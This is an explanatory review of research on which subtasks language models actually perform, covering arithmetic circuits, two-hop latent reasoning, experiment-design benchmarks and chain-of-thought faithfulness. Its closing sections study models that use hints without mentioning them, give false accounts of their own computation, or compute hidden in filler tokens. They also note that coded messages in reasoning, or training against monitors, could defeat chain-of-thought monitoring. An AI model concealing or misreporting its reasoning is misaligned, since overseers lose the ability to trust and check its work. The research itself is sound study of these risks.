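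Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then inserting a state for the right one. Inserting the model's own state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 on average, at the most effective layer. Inserting an artificial state calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A state calculated from powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. The helix evidently contains most of the information that GPT-J uses about the number when adding.

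Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, as the Clock does with angles. GPT-J's states fit a helix for the sum late in its calculation. But they could not isolate the operation that produces this helix, so they have better evidence for the intermediate results than for the steps between them. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm.

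Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, yet one concludes that the models have no single algorithm and the other that they use the Clock. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that detects a position on the circle of 10 would respond to every sum with a certain last digit, and someone who examined only that neuron could reasonably call it a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

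GPT-J's accuracy of 80.5 per cent would support neither description. It rules out faultless column addition, but not column addition with slips. A collection of heuristics would also be hard to test behaviourally, because the hypothesis predicts few particular errors until someone lists the heuristics and their strengths. Nikankin and colleagues compared problems that Llama3-8B got right and wrong, but they used internal rather than behavioural evidence. They found that the model gave wrong answers because its heuristics together gave the correct answer slightly less support, not because it had too few relevant heuristics.

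### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024, answers 36 + 59. They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. A feature is meant to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced one another as the model answered the sum.

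The trace shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither calculation needs a separate carry, because the estimate supplies the tens.

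Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit calculation in a different setting, by having the model complete a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

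The intervention shows that the feature can determine the last digit, but it is a single example and does not test the estimate of size. The substitute also only approximates Claude. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even successful traces capture only a small part of what the model does. They have good evidence for the two calculations, but they cannot rule out that some carrying happens elsewhere in the model.

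When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced Claude's answer in this longer conversation too, and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. An evaluator with only the correct answer and this explanation would probably have concluded that Claude used column addition.

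### What wrong answers can reveal

The model's errors could have cast doubt on that conclusion, even without a trace of its internal computation. A model that combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten, in either direction, whether or not the sum involves a carry. A model that adds by columns and sometimes forgets to carry should give answers that are ten too small, but only when the sum involves a carry. For 36 + 59, both hypotheses make 85 a likely mistake. For 32 + 43, which has no carry, only the first gives a reason to expect 65 or 85 instead of 75. If the model rarely makes mistakes, testers could look at which wrong answers it assigns the highest probability.

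Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a test like this on GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were ten too small and 27.9 per cent were ten too large. Forgotten carries do not seem to explain the answers that were ten too small, because the units digits were not significantly more likely to add up to more than ten in those cases than in the other errors.

GPT-J's output scores suggested a different explanation. They rose and fell with a period of ten, so numbers ten above or below the correct answer also scored highly, and they tended to be higher for smaller numbers. This evidence is behavioural in the wider sense. It counts against forgotten carries as the main cause of the errors, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove there was no difference. The pattern also fits several procedures that treat the last digit separately from the size of the number, so a tester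 would not have inferred the helix from it.

The newest large study of errors, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave them 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers became longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

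One kind of error was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually shifted it by one. This matches how the models appear to split numbers into tokens, with three digits per token for Claude and one for Gemini. GPT-5 also uses groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. The errors were therefore evidence about the units in which these models process numbers.

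The other kind was a "close carry" error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. If a model makes this error independently with probability *p* at each such column, it will correctly answer a sum containing *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For sums with 15 close carries, this assumption often predicted the position of the first error quite well, especially for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

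These models' errors on close carries could come from adding by columns and sometimes misjudging a carry, or from roughly estimating the size of the sum. The first digit of a sum depends on whether the remaining digits add up to enough to increase it, and an estimate is most likely to get this wrong when their total is just below or just above the threshold.

A more specific test could compare 340 + 250 with 345 + 254. In both sums, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units don't carry. If errors depend only on the total of the tens column, the model should be equally likely to give an answer 100 too large for both sums. If it estimates, it should make this error more often in the second sum, because 45 + 54 = 99 is closer to 100 than 40 + 50 = 90. Bie and colleagues grouped errors by the total of a single column, so their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

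Random sums would also rarely test a long carry. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) notes that a carry passes through every column, as in 55,555 + 44,445, in only a few of every 100,000 sums of five-digit numbers.

Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models they tested, and traces of smaller models cannot show how the larger ones add. The GPT-J and Llama findings cover only numbers that fit in one token, while a 50-digit number takes many. Claude Opus 4.1 may or may not add the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did, and newer models have since replaced both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and most of its errors disappeared.

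## Two-step questions and steps tested separately

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person working this out would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call Texas the bridge because it connects the two facts. When a model answers without writing out any steps first, Texas does not appear in its output.

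The model could reach "Austin" in at least two other ways. It may have memorised the answer from a text that described Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Or the mention of Dallas alone may suggest Austin, because the two cities often appear together in writing and only Austin is a state capital. The model doesn't need to identify Texas in either case, so one correct answer is consistent with all three explanations.

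Testers can check for simple associations by shortening the question. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used a public database to write 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a question like this if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter removed about 14 per cent of the questions for LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta. It catches a model that guesses a famous name or links Ono directly to the song. It may miss a model that has memorised the full question, because the shortened versions don't match the memorised text.

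### The gap between the steps and the whole

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often models fail to combine facts they can recall separately, and found a significant "compositionality gap" in several models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes this gap as the fraction of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both single-hop questions. If a model can answer both single-hop questions in 100 cases and answers the two-hop question correctly in 60 of them, the gap is 40 per cent.

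A large gap between a model's accuracy on the separate steps and on the full questions shows that the model does not reliably combine the facts it has. A small gap is much weaker evidence that it does combine them, since the model may have memorised the answers to the full questions.

In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts. Suppose a tester asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because Johansson is American, without working out that the year was 1984. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On questions where the models knew each fact separately, the best models answered about 80 per cent correctly when the answer to the first step was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year.

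Those models are now old, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The contrast between the two groups is still informative because the models could recall the separate facts in both. A single score for "two-step reasoning" would have averaged a task they could usually do with one they could hardly do.

### Facts that a model learned separately

Nobody can search a large model's training text thoroughly enough to be sure that two names never appeared together. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by making up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on these facts. The two facts in a pair always appeared in separate documents, in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could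 learn to combine facts. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct answer was no more probable than an answer taken at random from another question.

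The order in which a model stores facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A model processes a question layer by layer, so it can't use Hay to look up Showing if the fact linking Hay to Showing is stored in an earlier layer than the fact linking Russ to Hay. But if facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training earlier layers on the first facts and later layers on the second, and the model still failed.

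The result changed when one of the two facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala, then asked questions about that language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20 per cent of the questions that combined the two. The training text had never connected Nadia with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model could not have memorised the pairing. Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that language models can combine two facts without writing out the steps.

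This is unusually strong behavioural evidence for a subtask, and it relies on retraining, as Evans's test with 100 sentences did. However, training on the sentence about Nadia may have tied her name to everything the model associates with Scala, including Odersky, so that the later question retrieves Odersky directly. The model would then have combined the facts during training, not while answering. Researchers could test this with the kind of revision Davies proposed, by later teaching the model that someone else created Scala. A model that looks up Scala's creator each time should then change its answer about Nadia, but one that links her directly to Odersky might not.

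### Two and three steps in newer models

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, again used real facts, but chained together usually unrelated ones. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt avoided descriptions such as "17th US president", because so many texts use it to introduce Andrew Johnson that recognising him is barely a separate step. The questions also had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent.

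| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered some three-hop questions correctly, including one that asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

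The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more tokens to compute with. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent, and Opus 4's to 17 and 5 per cent, so a test without filler would have underestimated both models. Google does not let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to force it to answer immediately. He put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10 per cent.

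These results are good evidence against both shortcuts, because hardly any text connects Tesla with radon. Only the number 86 links the two, so a model that answers such questions correctly far more often than chance must somehow be using Tesla's age. This conclusion applies to the questions as a group, and it doesn't extend to Dallas and Austin, which many texts mention together.

Smaller models still do poorly on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains all the facts: three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Even after training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion weights reliably did better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but mostly lost this advantage when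 the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, it answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly. In all these tests, the models had to answer immediately, so the results are little guide to how well they do when they can write out the steps.

### Finding Texas inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised pairing or an association between Dallas and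 Austin, this change would not be expected to produce the capital of California.

The trace also contained a shortcut alongside the path through Texas, so two explanations that look like rivals to a behavioural tester were both partly correct. The swap does not show how much each path normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, which is a stronger change than removing them.

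Biran and colleagues investigated when the bridge appears. They saved a model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe something. If the model named John Lennon, they counted the bridge as present. Across six models, they found the bridge in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly.

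The bridge was often present even when the final answer was wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B, it appeared in 46 per cent of both the right and the wrong cases. But it first appeared later when the model was wrong, around layer 12 of 32 on average, compared with layer 9 when it was right. Three of the other models also showed a delay, sometimes a very small one. In the remaining two, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

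A model could fail a two-step question if it identifies the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact have already run. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which in effect gave the model more layers to finish. For up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer. This figure is an upper limit, because a model with 32 layers offers 496 ways to copy a state backwards, and one success was enough. The explanation may not hold in general. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models carry out the hops in successive layers and looks for other mechanisms that could support multi-hop answers.

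In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on invented facts. The network learned every fact separately, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It later combined pairs of facts it had never seen together if the second fact had already been the second step in another question. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network consistently failed, although it could state that fact when asked.

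Zhang and colleagues explain this by how the network's layers divide the work. When the network answers a single question, its lower layers look up the fact and its upper layers pass on the result. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they can do only for facts they have learned to look up. To test this explanation, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, supplied as internal states, without using any two-hop questions. The network then did much better on the combinations it had failed on. The same mechanism might explain why Llama 3 8B could use facts about Scala but not Hay's birthplace, since ordinary text may have required the model to use facts about Scala as a second step.

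Both the behavioural and the internal studies show that models sometimes use the bridge entity to reach the answer, but don't always do so even when they know both facts. The internal studies can also distinguish failures that look the same in the output, such as never identifying Lennon and identifying him too late. But the California swap covers only one question in one model, while Greenblatt's results cover many questions in models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

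### What separate scores predict

Suppose a model names the right state for 90 per cent of cities and the right capital for 80 per cent of states. If it answers questions about the capital of a city's state by combining these two steps, and success on one is independent of success on the other, it should be right 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on one step and 0.80 on the other when they are tested separately. If it combines the steps and fails them independently, it should score about 0.72 on the two-step questions. A score of 0.72 would not show that it combines them, because a model that had memorised the answers to 72 out of 100 full questions would get the same score. A model that does combine them could score anywhere from 0.70, if its failures never coincide, to 0.80, if it fails both steps on the same obscure places. A score of 0.85 would be more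 informative. Apart from lucky mistakes, a model that combines two steps cannot score higher than it does on its weaker step, so a model that scored 0.85 must be answering some questions in another way.

Testers can learn more by comparing answers question by question. If a model answers 72 of 100 two-step questions correctly by always combining the steps, it should also have both steps right for all 72, whereas a model that has memorised 72 answers unrelated to its success on the steps should have both right for only about 52. This comparison can still mislead, because a model is likely to have memorised both the separate facts and the full answers for famous places.

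A consistent error on the first step provides a better test of whether a model uses that step. Suppose a model consistently gives Tesla's age at death as 85. If it uses this age to find the element, it should answer "astatine", which is element 85, instead of the correct answer, "radon". There would be no reason to expect that particular mistake from a model that had memorised the correct full answer.

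Multiplying the scores can give a very poor prediction. For Nadia and the other fictional people, the product is about 0.64, but Llama 3 8B scored about 0.20. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of single-hop questions correctly, so the product for two hops is about 99 per cent. But Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which scored 31 per cent. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, so missing knowledge was not the main problem.

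Benchmarks that score each step also depend on someone's choice of steps. For *Omanic* (2026), annotators break four-hop questions into a chain of intermediate answers and check whether a solver has to complete every step. Their guidelines still allow them to rate a question as good even if background details might help a model narrow down the answer. A model may also answer the question through different steps from those in the chain.

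A separate test can even underestimate an ability that people use inside a larger task. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) described the relationships among six imaginary people and asked about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". One task was to name the person, and the other was to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Writing the formula looks like a natural first step towards finding the person. Five language models, which could write out their steps, produced the right formula 95.0 per cent of the time and the right person 79.8 per cent.

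People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 71.1 per cent on formulas and 82.8 per cent on persons. They evidently could find the person without being able to write the formula, although they must have worked out the structure of the phrase in some form. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since people chose the person from a menu but had to type the formula. Either way, their formula score would be a poor measure of how well they handle that structure when looking for the person.

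### Testing the choice of experiments

This problem arises on a larger scale in evaluations of how well AI can do research. A research project involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting the results, and the quality of the finished work doesn't show which of these a model did well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the design and interpretation of experiments by dividing the work between two models. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on a single H100 GPU.

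The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do them and took the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given result and the model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since the experts and the models used the same Coder, coding skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

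A model may design experiments differently when it does the whole job alone than when it works with a separate Coder, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the separate Coder. The ratio of these figures has a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.67. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore found no sign that dividing the work distorts the result, but they could have missed a sizeable effect.

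The similar scores also came from different ways of working. On its own, Opus 4.8 did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to pursue apparent improvements that were just noise in the validation scores.

Other benchmarks isolate different steps. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measures whether a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) scored the design of political science studies separately from the choice of question. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Evaluators can't multiply these scores the way they can in the example about capitals, because agreement with experts and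 a saving in computing time are not probabilities of success at successive steps of one project.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict experimental results, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same projects. They used a naive guess that repeats the last score as a baseline, and the models' errors have fallen about halfway from that baseline to the estimated minimum that random variation allows.

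A model that can predict a result on request may not do so while planning its own experiments. In one variant of the main test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, which they describe as different from its behaviour in other runs. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, although the confidence interval includes no improvement. The weights were the same, so the model could presumably have made such predictions all along. Its score on a separate prediction test would not have shown how often it used them.

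## Whether written reasoning shows the subtasks performed

In the tests of two-step questions, most models had to answer immediately, so their output never included the bridge between the two facts. Leading models now usually write a chain of thought before they answer, and an evaluator who reads it may find intermediate results such as the bridge or the carry.

If testers ask for the carry as well as the sum, the carry becomes part of a larger task. A table of stored sums could do this task too, if each of its 10,000 entries also contained the carry. It would give every carry correctly without using any of them to find the sum.

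### Three claims about a written step

Suppose a model writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" and then answers "85". An evaluator might make any of these claims:

- The model wrote the carry.
- The answer depended on the written carry, so the model would have answered differently if the text had contained "carry 0".
- The text describes the computation, so the model did carry a 1 on the way to 85.

When a model writes out its reasoning for an addition problem, the text can show that it wrote down a carry, but not that it used the carry to get its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly explained that it had carried a digit. It gave this explanation after answering, so the answer could not have depended on it.

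Researchers sometimes call a chain of thought "faithful" because the answer depends on it, and sometimes because it describes the model's computation. An essay on an online forum, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that a chain of thought can have either property without the other. A model may compute the answer to an easy question before it writes anything. Its text could then accurately describe how it found the answer, even though changing the text would not change the answer. A model could also write an argument that contains a coded message and base its answer on the message. The answer would then depend on the text, but not on the argument that people see in it.

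### Why some steps have to be written

When a model computes a result in a late layer, the earlier layers cannot use it, as seems to have happened with some of the two-step questions. If the model writes the result down, however, the new token enters at the first layer and every layer can use it. A model can therefore perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something.

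*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises the theory behind this limit. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that split into calculations it can do in parallel. Theorists believe this excludes tracking five shuffled cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, because each swap starts from the result of the one before. A transformer that writes a long enough chain of thought can solve such problems.

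The forum essay's case for reading the steps depends on this limit. Any information a model needs to carry from one long stretch of calculation to the next has to go through the text, which is usually in a human language. The argument applies only to problems too long for the model to solve without writing, and it shows only that the text contains the information in some form, which may not be the form a reader assumes.

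### Hints that models use without mentioning

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced them. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20 per cent of these cases, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

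Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning describes its computation by introducing a cause of its answer and checking whether the text mentions it. An omission shows that the text is incomplete, but not that the model skipped the steps it did write. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to chains of thought that are incomplete rather than false.

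A model can also follow a hint like the professor's remark without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore repeated the test with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It used mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts. Each answer was a whole number, so the models were unlikely to guess it. METR added one of 131 clues, some of which required calculation, and inferred from a correct answer that the model had used the clue.

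METR also measured how well each model could interpret each clue without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to interpret this way. The model plausibly left out both its steps and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs.

This result depends on a fairly lenient standard. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the text contains the steps from the clue to the answer, even though the story about the dream is false. Under a stricter standard that required models to admit using the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. The lenient standard is the relevant one for subtasks, because an evaluator can learn whether a model multiplied 8 by 2 without knowing where it found the numbers.

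METR had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more open about using them.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. They measured how often each model gave a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5 with simple hints, but was at most 5 points with hints that required calculation. Models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not work them out silently or because they were less inclined to follow them, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

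Models differ in which steps they have to write out. One set of hints gave the position of the answer as the remainder when a product such as 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Most of the models had to write out reasoning to find the position, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The last two digits of each number determine the remainder, so 81 and 50 are enough, and a model does not need the full product, although Dhoot and Hao describe the two models as multiplying without a chain of thought. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed about the same when the numbers grew from three digits to four or five, as expected if the models use this shortcut.

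Models often wrote out the steps even when they could have done without them. For every combination of model and type of hint, the model omitted the steps in fewer than 30 per cent of the runs in which it followed the hint. Dhoot and Hao warn that models could stop writing out the steps if developers trained them against programs that monitor their reasoning.

### Dots in place of steps

Models usually answer more accurately after writing a chain of thought, but the extra tokens might help regardless of their content. Pfau and colleagues tested this by replacing the steps with dots. They trained a small transformer of 34 million weights to search a list of two-digit codes for three that add up to 00, adding each digit separately and ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. In a written solution, the model gives the sum of every pair, such as 90 for 73 and 27, and looks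 for a third code that brings the total to 00.

The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100 per cent accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer, and 94 per cent on a second task. The dots contain no pair sums, so the answers could not depend on the meaning of the text. The dots helped because the model could add different pairs at different positions, in activations that readers do not see. Better accuracy after a chain of thought therefore does not by itself show that the answer depended on what the model wrote.

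The model learned to use dots only because its training also included written solutions in which every pair sum could be calculated independently. It did not learn to use dots when later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones. The theory also implies that dots cannot replace written steps in the cup problem, because dots add positions but no layers.

In tests from 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing on common benchmarks from dots used as filler. Greenblatt found, using three-hop questions, that larger and newer models benefit from filler without being specially trained to use it. Brauer and colleagues found that dots and similar filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with public weights, from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations.

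They also recorded the model's activations at the dots for questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and inserted them while the model answered a question about a different fact. In 13 per cent of cases, the model gave the answer that fitted the inserted fact. Even when it did not, that answer usually became much more probable. A reader would have seen the same row of dots in both cases.

When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the written steps, the values were spread over the row of dots, in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. So the written steps described something about the computation, at least for these short problems with a fixed format. However, the evidence for this comes from the model's activations, and no one could have obtained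 it by reading the steps.

### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, a task in which a program can check every written step. Each solution in the training text came after a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The trace listed the squares A\* considered and their estimated distance from the goal.

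For one group of models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze came with a different maze's trace. The solutions remained correct. The table gives results for one type of maze.

| Text before the solution in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Trace for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Trace for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

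The model in the last row cannot have solved its mazes by carrying out the searches it wrote, because those searches never fitted the mazes. Its written reasoning therefore clearly does not describe its computation. Whether its answers depended on that text is unknown, because the researchers did not edit the traces and rerun the models. The model might have used the traces much as other models use dots.

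The result for correct traces is less damaging to the case for reading the steps. When that model solved a maze, its trace was almost always valid, as one would expect if it followed the search. For another type of maze, 81.1 per cent of the traces for solved mazes were valid. The standard is strict, because a single illegal move makes the whole trace invalid.

Rewarding correct answers can weaken the connection between a model's written steps and its solution. Developers of reasoning models commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers whatever steps come before them. When Valmeekam and colleagues used it with the second type of maze, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Validity did not fall with the first type of maze.

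### Editing the text and rerunning the model

Testers can intervene on a chain of thought without access to the model's activations. The model reads its own text before it answers, so they can change the text and let the model continue. In the addition example, they could replace "carry 1" with "carry 0" in the working for 47 + 38. If the model then answers 75, the answer depended on the written carry. They could also insert "carry 1" into the working for 42 + 31 and see whether the answer rises from 73 to 83.

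Editing the written carry is still a behavioural test, because the edited text is an input and the answer is an output, but it isolates the carry in a way that changing the question cannot. If many such edits produce the predicted answers, they show that the model and its text together use carrying as a subtask, because the written carry takes the right value and the rest of the calculation depends on it. The edits do not show how the model got from 7 + 8 to 15, because it wrote no steps between them.

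An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them. The forum essay compares such edits to a machine that takes over someone's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The person then regains control and has to name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", they are correcting a mistake they would never have made, which tells us little about how they normally reason. A model that answers 85 after "carry 0" may likewise have noticed the error or added the numbers again.

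Rerunning the model also recalculates its activations from the edit onward, so an edit cannot show whether the answer depended on the word "carry" or on something else the model computed at that position. Brauer and colleagues could separate these only by replacing the activations and leaving the text unchanged. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a similar objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

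Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps influence a model's answer by editing them. They interrupted the model immediately after a step and recorded the probability of the answer it would eventually have given. Then they slightly altered the numbers in the step and measured the change in that probability. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two changes. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the step scores (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11.

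The researchers called steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". In a revised version of the paper that covers models from 2026, nearly 60 per cent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of mathematics problems were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps hardly reduced Nemotron's accuracy.

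These figures measure whether the answer depended on the text, and they probably overstate how many steps were useless. Because the method interrupts the model right after each step, it can miss a step that matters only later. For instance, a model stopped after the first line of a long proof might give the right answer a probability of 1 per cent whatever that line contains. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps scored higher on average.

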